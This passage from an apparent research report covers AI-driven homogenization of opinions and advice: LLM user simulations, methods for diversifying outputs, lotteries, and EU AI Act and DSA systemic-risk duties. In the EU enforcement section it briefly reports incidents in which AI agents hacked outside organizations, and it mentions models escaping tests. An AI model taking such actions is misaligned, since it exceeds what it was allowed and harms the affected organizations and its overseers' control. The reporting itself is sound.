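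The two studies' results differ partly because many General Social Survey questions are close to what participants had already discussed, while Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, which an unreleased assistant would also present. Most of the twins ran on GPT-4.1, but newer models did no better overall.

The twins were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They were also more favourable to technology than the people they imitated, and more willing to accept hiring by algorithm. Simulated users like these might follow an assistant's advice more readily than real ones would.

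Simulations may be less accurate for minorities. *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (2026) reports too little variety both between simulated groups and within them. In the study by Park and colleagues, additional information from interviews improved accuracy overall but widened the gap between the best- and worst-predicted racial groups by 1.8 points. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation.

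The wording of the agents' instructions can also reverse a result. In another study by Zhu and colleagues, simulated clients with personas preferred one version of a contract letter by 17 percentage points, while those without personas preferred the other by almost 16. The rest of the prompt had changed too, so the personas may not explain the whole reversal.

### Agents that are alike from the start

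Loss of variety is especially hard to simulate, because agents that share a model start out alike and can become more alike without outside influence. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, had 25 agents discuss contested topics for ten rounds. They paired each discussion with a solo run, in which the same agents saw only their own earlier replies. Even alone, the agents lost an average of 44% of the variance in their opinions. The groups ended with less variance than the solo agents in 98 of 108 runs, and in 53 runs every agent that held a position was on the same side.

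Suppose the variance in simulated agents' opinions falls from 100 to 40 after a discussion, but falls to 56 when the agents are alone. Someone who saw only the discussion would attribute the whole drop of 60 to it, although it added only 16. Researchers would overstate an assistant's effect in the same way if they only compared a population before and after using it. Narrowing that happens without any interaction may explain some of the convergence that Qiu and colleagues saw when a small model played 100 people consulting a shared authority.

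A run without the assistant corrects this mistake, but not the opinions that agents start with. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) had 40 characters each choose a reaction to an event, and on average 68.5% chose the same one. When the researchers asked the model directly how a population would divide, it gave the most common reaction only 35.8%. The effective number of reactions, based on entropy, was about 2.2 when the characters chose and 4.3 when the model estimated the division directly. Starting opinions may also have little effect on the outcome. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) found that the opinion on which agents converged depended mostly on the topic and the model's own bias.

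These problems can distort a test in opposite directions. Suppose real users' support for a policy averages 40 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and the assistant's answers favour a position of 60. Agents running on the assistant's model might start closer to its view, with an average of 55 and a standard deviation of 14. They might also agree too readily, which *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) calls a common problem in such simulations.

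| | Real users | Agents as persuadable as people | Agents that agree too readily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved towards the assistant's view | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Rise in the average | 2 points | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Fall in the standard deviation | 2 points | 1.4 points | 4.2 points |

The agents in the last column understate the shift in the average and show more than twice the actual loss of variety, so no single correction factor would fix both errors.

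### Making the agents less alike

A developer should at least avoid simulating an assistant's users with the assistant's own model. Using several companies' models would add variety, but these models share many errors, and the differences between them may not resemble the differences between people.

Simulated samples match real ones more closely when the model is trained on human answers. Park and colleagues measured eight ways in which the two differ, including too little variation in the simulated samples. Simulations based on interviews and surveys closed about 54% of the typical gap left by simulations based on demographic facts, and training an open model on other participants' answers raised this to 69%. But that model was trained on answers to the same questions it was tested on, and nobody has such answers for an assistant that people haven't used.

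Researchers can also combine agents with a small human trial. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examines a method that uses a sample of real people to correct the agents' predictions for a larger group. If *r* is the correlation between people's answers and the agents' predictions, even unlimited predictions make *n* human answers worth at most

n / (1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.20, as in the study of digital twins, 1,000 people plus any number of twins provide about as much information as 1,042 people. With a correlation of 0.8, they would provide about as much as 2,800 people.

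Simulations can also do without language models. In simple ones, such as the one of 100 writers and their shared assistant, agents follow a few mathematical rules and researchers choose how varied the agents are at the start. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated research teams that each face a series of yes-or-no decisions, where the best choice on one can depend on the others. An AI could advise on only some of the decisions. Giving every team the same advice helped only if those decisions were largely separate from the rest and teams used the AI in moderation. Otherwise, the teams settled too early on similar, inferior solutions.

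Simple agents take so little compute that researchers can run them under thousands of different assumptions and find where a conclusion stops holding. But these agents can't read an assistant's answers, so researchers have to assume how strongly people respond to those answers.

### Direction, thresholds and size

Simulations are better at predicting the direction of a difference than its size. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that simulations got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments with both people and agents. The agents' effects had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ones, but even agents built from interviews and surveys typically produced effects 4.9 times too large. The sample a trial needs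 is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a developer who used these results to plan a trial would recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people required.

Simulated agents don't reliably show even the direction of very small effects. In one of the five experiments, the effect on people was 0.04 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Agents given demographic facts showed an effect of 0.23, and agents given survey answers showed −0.16, both statistically significant. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved American voters by 0.034 standard deviations, so a slant of that size is too small for these agents to measure.

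Simulations can also show that a threshold exists, such as how much researchers can rely on uniform advice before it hurts them, and what that threshold depends on. Finding its exact value requires data on how real people respond.

Before release, simulated populations may be most useful for stress tests. A developer could simulate a population in which 90% of people use one assistant, or in which the assistant agrees with everyone, without exposing anyone to the consequences. If opinions collapse onto one view in that simulation but not in a run without the assistant, the developer has good reason to run a trial with people. If no harm appears, the developer has learned less, because the simulated agents may lack the habit that would cause it. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) recommends treating simulated results as hypotheses wherever there is no human benchmark, and testing them on any small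 human samples available.

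## Would more varied answers help, and at what cost?

If a trial shows that an assistant sends everyone to the same café, the obvious remedy is to vary its answers. A developer could put several options in each answer, give different users different answers, or fit each answer to the person who asked. An assistant can have one of these kinds of variety without another.

### Within an answer, between users, and by fit

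Suppose 1,000 people ask where to eat, and an assistant gives them all the same five restaurants in the same order. Each answer contains five options, and people can choose differently from the list, but there is no variety between the answers. If 60% take the first restaurant and 10% take each of the others, the effective number of restaurants is 1 / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 2.5, compared with 1 if everyone takes the first.

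A second assistant names one of the five at random. This raises the effective number to 5 but sends some vegetarians to the steakhouse. A third asks people what they like and recommends accordingly, so its answers vary only as much as their tastes do.

Assistants already offer some variety within answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, 132 of 750 answers contained several. Dhingra (2026) reports in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that current models tend to gather several perspectives into one answer, which reduces variety between answers.

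*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) reports an experiment in which each of GPT-4o's lists of ideas was about as varied as a person's, but the model's lists resembled one another more than people's did. Ninety-nine people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o each produced ten ideas for fitness products, which the researchers sorted by type of exercise, psychological need and form of product. Within a session, the model reached new categories as fast as a person did, at about one per idea. Across all the sessions, the model's ideas covered only 89 combinations of categories, while people's covered 208.

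An assistant needs information about its users to tailor its answers to them. In the mathematical model in *When to Ask a Question* (2026), an assistant that knows little about its users can't vary its answers much between them, and asking more questions can help. But an assistant that matches its opinions to each user's can also push people apart.

### Asking for several answers

The easiest methods change only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues, who traced part of the narrowing to raters' preference for typical text, propose one called Verbalized Sampling. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five and the probability of each. The model then tends to give a typical spread of jokes rather than the single most typical one. When the task was to name American states, ordinary prompts kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. With Verbalized Sampling, the probabilities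 that Claude 4 Sonnet stated were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

Verbalized Sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary requests did. After preference training, one open model kept 24% of its base model's variety with ordinary requests and 67% with Verbalized Sampling. Some of the benefit comes from asking for several answers. When people rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), the average was 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for requests for five jokes, and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling, which also asks for probabilities. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or slightly worse. Producing several answers at once also lowered their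 quality somewhat, though less in larger models.

The method creates variety between users only if the app draws one of the five jokes at random for each user. If it shows everyone all five, or only the most likely one, every user sees the same thing. The draw is best made with an ordinary random number generator, because assistants are bad at choosing at random. They are better at describing a range of answers. In most of the experiments in *CogGym* (2026), the spread of human answers was closer to what Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted than to the spread of the model's own answers over ten runs.

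Another method is to give each session a different persona. Deng and colleagues tried 99 creative figures from the fitness industry, which raised the number of combinations from 89 to 164. Using 99 randomly chosen invented people, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised it to 208, the same as for real people. They suggest that texts often mention famous innovators together, so the innovators' names lead a model to similar ideas. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the advantage of ordinary personas was smaller, and sessions without personas started from even more similar ideas.

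These counts don't show whether the ideas were good. The personas also have to differ between users, because a product with one eccentric persona would give everyone the same eccentricities. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* makes a similar criticism of methods that offer one uniform kind of creativity to everyone who asks similar questions.

### Training for variety

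Ordinary preference training teaches a model to prefer the best-scoring answer to the worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change which answers it compares:

1. The model writes many answers to the same request.
2. A reward model scores them, and the method keeps one group near the top and another near the bottom.
3. The model learns to prefer the rarest answer in the top group to the most common answer in the bottom group.

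In the paper's test, models invented people. The 10,000 people GPT-4o invented had only about 38 different occupations. For a small Llama model, the share of names, cities and occupations that were distinct averaged 54% with the new method and 9% with ordinary preference training, so it was about six times as high with the new method. The paper's summary calls this 45.6% more diverse, but that figure is the difference in percentage points.

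The summary also reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity, with a 6.4% loss of quality. Those figures come from a task in which the model listed five keywords for a story title. When an untrained model turned the keywords into one-paragraph stories, the stories contained 15% more distinct words and scored about 2% lower.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, train a model on collections of valid answers, such as many people's replies to the same survey question. The model receives a description of the task and predicts the answers one after another. Because they come in random order, it does best by spreading its probabilities as widely as the answers vary. On 22 tasks with many correct answers, the tuned models produced an average of 37 different correct answers in 100 attempts, compared with 12 for ordinary assistants and 6 for base models. They also matched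 the spread of human opinions much better than ordinary assistants did. But they generally did worse than those assistants on standard tests with one right answer, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need separate models for the two kinds of task.

Other methods train a model to produce variety on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) does this with special markers for different kinds of answer, and *PRISM* (2026) is also meant to make variety controllable. No provider appears to have published results from using any of these methods in a released assistant.

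Training for fit has a different problem, because raters can't choose an answer that nobody shows them. Some people who write "I'm struggling with a loss" would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (a different Zhang), compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the answers of 21 models. In English, the models' answers fitted only 41% of people's preferences. Four ordinary answers from one model included a traditional one 15% of the time, which rose to 60% when the prompt asked for four answers representing diverse values.

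The researchers used such prompts to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In separate experiments, models trained on sets of more varied answers learned to express a chosen value much better than models trained on ordinary sets, though another model judged the results. A company could use this data to tailor answers to different users. But if it averaged everyone's ratings into a single score, it would still train the model to give everyone the same compromise.

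### Why temperature and more models do less than expected

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. At temperature T, the software raises each possible word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If post-training has cubed the probabilities of four equally good answers, a temperature of 3 applied to whole answers would exactly undo the change.

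But temperature applies to every word, including those with only one sensible choice. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a particular wrong word at each point in a 100-word answer. About one answer in ten will contain a mistake. At a temperature of 3, the chance rises to about 9% per word, and the average answer contains nine mistakes.

Experiments also show that temperature has a limited effect on variety. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), an ordinary Llama model at a temperature of 1.2 still wrote less varied stories than a model trained for variety did at 0.8. The study of 21 models found no steady relation between temperature and the range of values in their answers; different words can express the same view. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models thinking in a mixture of languages at a temperature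 of 1 produced as much variety as they did thinking in English at 2.

Mixing models helps only if their most common answers differ. Suppose two models each give four answers in shares of 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. If both rank the answers in the same order, splitting users between the models leaves the effective number of answers at 2.0. If the second model swaps the top two, the number rises only to 2.4. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues trained models to express particular values, answers from one model prompted for diversity were much better training data than ordinary answers from 21 models.

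Mixing models may work better for some tasks. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that different models covered largely separate ranges of opinion in simulations. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), programs written by language models tended to fail on the same tests, but less so than programs written by people.

### Lotteries for scarce goods

When there are too few jobs or kidneys for everyone who deserves one, fairness may be a reason to vary who gets them. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, base their argument on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim. A person has a claim to something if fairness requires that they get it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one overrides the other's claim. A lottery at least gives both a chance.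 Broome thinks that people with slightly unequal claims should get slightly unequal chances, so a patient with a 51% chance of survival should not automatically beat one with 49%.

Their second argument is that the predictions behind such decisions are uncertain. A fixed cutoff turns small, possibly mistaken differences in score into certain rejection, and employers using the same software will keep rejecting the same people.

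A lottery doesn't have to include everyone. An employer with 100 interviews to offer could give 50 to the top 50 applicants and fill the other 50 by lottery from the next 100. In one simulation by Jain and colleagues, a partial lottery lowered decision-makers' expected benefit by about 2% and lowered the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20%.

They also tested lotteries on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. With one type of model, choosing the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk was right 64.3% of the time. They then retrained the model 11 times on different samples and held a lottery for people whom only some of the versions ranked in the top quarter. The lottery filled about a third of the places, and accuracy fell only to 64.1%.

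Each decision-maker has to hold its own draw. Someone with a 30% chance of an interview at each of five employers has an 83% chance of getting at least one if the draws are independent, but only 30% if a shared vendor makes one draw for all five. Neither arrangement increases the total number of interviews.

One objection to varied answers is that like cases should be treated alike, so two identical applicants who get different letters seem to have a complaint. But a lottery gives two patients with equal claims to one kidney the same chance, though no procedure can give them the same outcome. The case against a lottery is stronger when claims are very unequal. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that it would be a great unfairness if a weighted lottery gave medicine to someone who would otherwise lose a finger, while another patient died without it. Partial lotteries avoid this by leaving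 the strongest and weakest claims out of the draw.

The reply is right when nothing is scarce. A court can acquit two innocent people, so it has no reason to draw lots between them, and Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal. Most of what assistants provide isn't scarce either, because a correct answer for one user takes nothing from another. The fairness argument for lotteries therefore applies to an assistant's advice only when it recommends something that can run out, such as a job or a restaurant table.

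### A dose, a restaurant, a pension and a moral question

Two patients who are alike in every medically relevant way should get the same dose of a drug. Patients who differ may need different doses, but these should be chosen to fit each patient, and random variation would only move some of them away from the best dose. Similarly, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that more varied prompts lowered a model's score in competition mathematics, where each problem has one right answer. In Dhingra's example, a question about severe chronic pain, answers should agree on safe doses and drug interactions, but each answer should offer a range of treatments. If doctors don't know which of two doses is better, randomizing could help them find out, but that is a clinical trial and needs the patients' consent.

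**A restaurant.** Here the number of people who get the same answer matters. Suppose an empty restaurant is worth 8 points to a diner, and crowding takes off 4 points times the share of users who go there. If everyone goes, each gets 4 points. A second restaurant loses points to crowding in the same way but is worth *d* points less when empty. If crowding costs up to *k* points, the average user does best when the share who go to the better restaurant is

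½ + d / (4k)

or everyone, if this comes to 1 or more.

| Second restaurant when empty | Share sent to the better one | Points at the better one | Points at the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 56% | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| 4 points | 75% | 5 | 3 |
| 0 points | 100% | 4 | – |

In the first row, everyone gets more than the 4 points they would get if all went to the same place. In the second, the average rises to 4.5, but a quarter of users get only 3 points so that the others have shorter queues. In general, everyone gains if the difference in quality is less than two-thirds of the crowding penalty. If it is between two-thirds and twice the penalty, variety raises the average but leaves some users worse off, and beyond that it has no benefit. Without crowding, as with the drug dose, variety has no benefit if the options differ at all in quality.

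If the same people ask every week and the assistant draws again each time, the users in the second row will average 4.5 points each, so everyone gains in the long run. But someone choosing a university course usually gets only one draw.

For pension savings, most of the benefit comes from variety within each answer. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance of failing. If an assistant picked one company at random for each saver, about one saver in a hundred would lose everything. If it recommended the same fund of all 100 companies to everyone, each saver would lose about 1% on average.

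Those savers would still depend on the same fund manager. An assistant could reduce this risk by spreading them across several managers who offer the same kind of fund at the same price. It should not include more expensive funds just to add variety. If investments grow by 5% a year, a saver who pays 0.7% in annual fees instead of 0.2% ends up with about 17% less after 40 years. Savers of different ages may need different funds, but the assistant would again be choosing funds to suit each saver's needs.

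Suppose people ask an assistant a contested moral question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. If the assistant argued for a side at random, average opinion might not change, but chance would decide which way each person was steered. If it fitted its conclusion to users' existing views, it would tell them only what they already think. It seems better to give everyone the same facts and the strongest arguments on each side, and to use what they say about their values to decide which points need more explanation. Any argument missing from this answer would be missing for everyone, so the assistant could also vary which less familiar arguments it includes. The question about grief is different, because the user's faith is a good reason to give a religious reply.

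### Whether to tell users

When several options are equally good, an assistant loses nothing by saying that it picked one at random, and the user can then ask for the others. In the restaurant example, the options are unequal. Suppose users know how good both restaurants are and how crowded each will be, and choose for themselves. In the first row of the table, about 62% go to the better restaurant and everyone gets 5.5 points, almost the same as the average of 5.53 under the assistant's split. In the second row, everyone goes to the better restaurant and gets 4 points, so the benefit of variety disappears.

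Hiding the fact that it is spreading users out is most useful to a provider when it has to send some of them somewhere they would not choose to go. Those users asked for advice in their own interest, so the provider should tell them that it is also trying to spread people out. If they then ignore the advice, the provider could offer them an incentive to follow it, such as a discount at a quieter restaurant.

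Users currently can't find out for themselves whether a company is deliberately varying its answers. *Ask Again* (2026) sent repeated requests to three live AI services in July 2026 to see how often the answers agreed. It could not determine whether differences came from the search results, the model, the companies' own experiments or the way it had collected the answers.

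## What does EU law require of providers about effects on society?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to look for systemic risks and reduce them. The Act doesn't mention answers that are too similar, so whether a provider has to look for population-scale harms depends mostly on how one reads the definition of systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also allowed the European Commission to demand from AI companies information that users can't get themselves.

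### The definition and the duties

Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) explains that these are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the Union market, which is the EU's single market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
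3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on the model to the people who use them.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can designate other models, partly based on how many users they have.

Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

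The duty to assess and mitigate is the one most likely to cover population-scale harms. But the only test Article 55 names is adversarial testing, or red teaming, which is poorly suited to finding them. Incident reports are also unlikely to help when the harm is gradual. If a billion people's opinions slowly become more alike, a provider can't identify a particular incident to report.

### What the Commission has done so far

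The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In extreme cases, the office could even recall models, a Commission spokesman said in September, as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The office is hiring 38 more people to monitor AI companies, according to McNeil's Associated Press report, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

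The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, links these requests to two incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

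None of the reported requests is about many users receiving the same advice. The question about monitoring comes closest, because a provider would need to study usage to find such a pattern.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Complaints probably won't reveal many population-scale harms, since someone who received a sound recommendation has nothing to complain about. An employee who has seen the overall figures would be a better source.

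Hiring software comes under a separate part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses of AI. Those rules will not apply until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The rules apply to each system separately, so two employers could both comply and still reject the same people.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how providers can meet their duties. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the full text reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025). Independent experts drafted the part on systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

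Providers that sign the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only harmful manipulation is close to the subject of population-scale harms. The Code describes it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. This would cover a campaign that used an assistant to win votes, but it is a poor fit for an accidental slant, because nobody planned the distortion or chose a target. A provider could also test how persuasive its model is when told to persuade, as many experiments have done, without learning which views the model's ordinary answers favour.

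Under Measure 2.1, providers must also list other risks from the model that could be systemic. They must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must also draw on a set of examples that includes risks to public mental health, democratic processes, economic security and non-discrimination. A careful provider could therefore list voting advice that favours two parties as a risk to democratic processes, and advice that makes investors sell together as a risk to economic security.

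Listing a risk doesn't oblige the provider to do anything about it. The provider next examines the risk's characteristics to decide whether it is systemic. The Code treats the three conditions from Article 3(65) as essential and other characteristics as only contributing. Several of the contributing characteristics describe population-scale harms well, such as growing with the model's reach, setting off chain reactions or being hard to reverse. The Code also names the number of users, discriminatory bias and interactions with other AI models as possible sources of systemic risk. But a risk with all of these features is still not systemic if it fails one of the three conditions.

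If a provider does identify such a risk, the Code gives it suitable tools. Measure 3.2 covers a model's effects as well as its capabilities, and lists simulations as a possible method. Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release, with examples that include collecting user feedback, supporting independent research, and privacy-preserving logging of the model's inputs and outputs. The logging example mentions watermarks and metadata, which help trace where a text came from, but counting how often an assistant gives the same advice would require the kind of usage analysis that Anthropic and Google have developed.

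Providers must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. Evaluators could use this access to run audits with invented users, but the measure doesn't let them see real conversations.

The provider then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 normally requires it to define risk levels by what the model can do, such as how much it would help someone build a weapon. This works badly for correlated advice, because a model doesn't become more capable by sending every buyer to the same supplier. But for risks outside the four specified ones, providers can choose other criteria if capability levels are unsuitable. For instance, a provider could decide that no stock should receive more than 5% of its assistant's recommendations to buy.

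### Near-identical financial advice to millions

Suppose 50 million people in the EU use the same assistant, and banks have built its model into their own apps. When prices start to fall, nearly everyone who asks the model gets advice to sell the same funds. The advice is reasonable for each person, but the combined sales turn a modest fall into a crash.

The risk easily meets two of the three conditions. A crash has a significant impact on the Union market, even if "market" refers only to commerce, and the banks' apps carry the advice along the value chain. The risk would less clearly meet the value-chain condition if everyone used the provider's own app, because the advice would spread among users without passing through other companies.

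The hard step is to show that the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three ways to read this condition:

| What "specific" could mean | Would the crash qualify? |
|---|---|
| Only the most advanced models create this type of risk | No, because an older model could give everyone the same advice |
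| The risk is significantly greater with the most advanced models | Only if better models make such a crash much more likely or more severe |
| The most advanced models have the capability behind the risk, even if other models have it too | Yes, because they can all give financial advice |

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open law, but they conclude that the second reading is correct. The Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and computing power, and the Commission's guidelines treat them as more than the ordinary ability to produce text. The second reading also fits the Act's definition of risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity.

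This reading can exclude a large risk and include a smaller one. Suppose shared advice from last year's best model would cause an average of €1 billion in damage a year, and the newest model would cause €1.05 billion. The newest model adds only 5%, so the risk is probably not specific to it. Another risk that rose from €20 million to €200 million would pass easily, although it is less than a fifth as large. (It would still have to meet the other two conditions.)

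The evidence on whether better models make a market crash more likely is mixed. More accurate models agree with each other more often when they are wrong, which suggests that the risk grows with capability. But recent models in several families mention a wider range of claims than their predecessors did. Nobody has measured whether investors who use a better model are more likely to sell at the same time. With so little evidence, a provider could reasonably conclude that the risk isn't systemic and do nothing more about it.

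One could avoid the difficulty by arguing that the best models are more dangerous because more people use and trust them. In an early draft of their paper, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) made this argument about discrimination. They found mixed evidence on whether bias grows as models advance, but concluded that large-scale discrimination counts as systemic, partly because the most advanced models have such wide uses. The same argument would cover financial advice. Its weakness is that the definition already mentions reach as a source of market impact. If having many users were also enough to make a risk specific to advanced capabilities, the first condition would exclude very little.

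### Whether the scope is too narrow

Hacker and colleagues think the Act confuses what makes a risk systemic with which companies should have to deal with it. An older model can do widespread harm if enough products depend on it. There may still be good reasons to exempt its provider, such as sparing small companies the cost or concentrating enforcement on the most likely sources of harm. Hacker and colleagues want the law to state such exemptions openly, without implying that exempt models can't create systemic risks.

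Because the definition is tied to the most advanced models, its threshold also shifts as models improve. A model could lose its classification because a rival released a better one, even if its own users and answers stayed the same. Hacker and colleagues also object to the condition about the Union market. An assistant that narrows public debate may do serious damage that doesn't show up in any market. They would therefore read "market" to include the fundamental rights on which the EU has built it.

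They also criticize the Code for leaving fundamental rights out of its four specified risks. The longer list of possible risks can still cover discrimination, but they doubt that providers and the AI Office will give it much attention.

In a statement published with the European Commission's chapter, the experts who led the drafting gave their reasons for a narrow scope. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, because the core of the legal definition is that a risk must be specific to frontier capabilities. They warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations could soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to raise or supplement it and to clarify that the duties cover only frontier-specific risks.

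The drafters were right that a voluntary code can't widen the law it is meant to explain. According to Hacker and colleagues, including more everyday harms would also have made providers' costs harder to predict. These are reasonable grounds for a narrow code, but they don't show that harms from ordinary capabilities are small.

A broader definition would still leave a gap, because each provider assesses the risks that stem from its own model. In the earlier example, 20,000 users followed an assistant's advice to sell a share worth $97 and pushed its price down from $100 to $80. If five providers had each advised a fifth of those users, each would calculate that its own users had lowered the price from $100 to $96, close to what the share was worth. All five could truthfully report that they had found no serious problem. Hacker and colleagues include such cases in their framework as systemic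 risks that arise from several models at once. The Code comes close to covering them when it lists interactions with other AI models as a source of risk, but these five assistants give the same advice without ever interacting.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, avoids some of these problems. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology is. These services must assess risks in four areas:

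- illegal content
- fundamental rights, including non-discrimination and consumer protection
- public debate, elections and public security
- public health, the protection of minors, gender-based violence, and physical and mental well-being

Providers don't have to show that a risk affects the Union market. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risks better than the newer AI Act does.

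ChatGPT came under these rules on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that no other AI chatbot had been designated before. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, so it may not yet have assessed any of these risks.

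The designation covers ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the duties that follow: risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits, access to data and public reports. Access to data could matter most here, because the DSA lets approved researchers request data from a very large service to study systemic risks. Until now, most outsiders have had to test chatbots using invented users.

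The voting advice that the Dutch data protection authority tested fits the DSA well, because elections are on the law's list of systemic risks. OpenAI would have to consider whether ChatGPT's search answers push voters towards a few parties, even if an older model would do the same. It is less clear whether the same duty covers answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. A voter might get the same advice either way and not notice whether ChatGPT had searched.

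The DSA applies less clearly to the investors who sell together, because its list of systemic risks doesn't mention financial stability. Consumer protection is probably the closest entry. The AI Act could fill this gap in principle. According to its Recital 118, when a model is part of a very large platform or search engine, compliance with the DSA normally counts as compliance with the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. But a crash caused by shared advice would have to meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, including the condition about advanced capabilities.

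### American guidance and group claims

American guidance is more explicit about homogenization. In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, which lists harmful bias or homogenization among twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST warns that overly uniform outputs can lead to unreliable decisions, and that a foundation model can become a single point of failure for everything built on it. The guidance is voluntary. Much of its advice on this risk concerns bias between groups, but a model without such bias can still give everyone the same answer.

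People who have been harmed could also go to court, but population-scale harms are hard to prove one person at a time. Suppose a billion users receive the health advice that injures one in 100,000, and another nine in 100,000 would have had the same injury anyway. The advice then caused 10,000 of the 100,000 injuries, so the chance that it caused any one person's injury is 10%. An American civil court usually asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so all 100,000 people could sue separately and lose.

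A group claim could solve this problem if the court looked at the total harm. In *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (1984), the legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed making companies pay in proportion to the probability that they caused each injury. If each injury is worth $50,000, the advice did $500 million of harm, and the company would pay exactly that amount by giving each of the 100,000 people $5,000. Most of the money would go to uninjured people, and the injured would get only a tenth of their loss, but the company would still have the right incentive to improve its advice.

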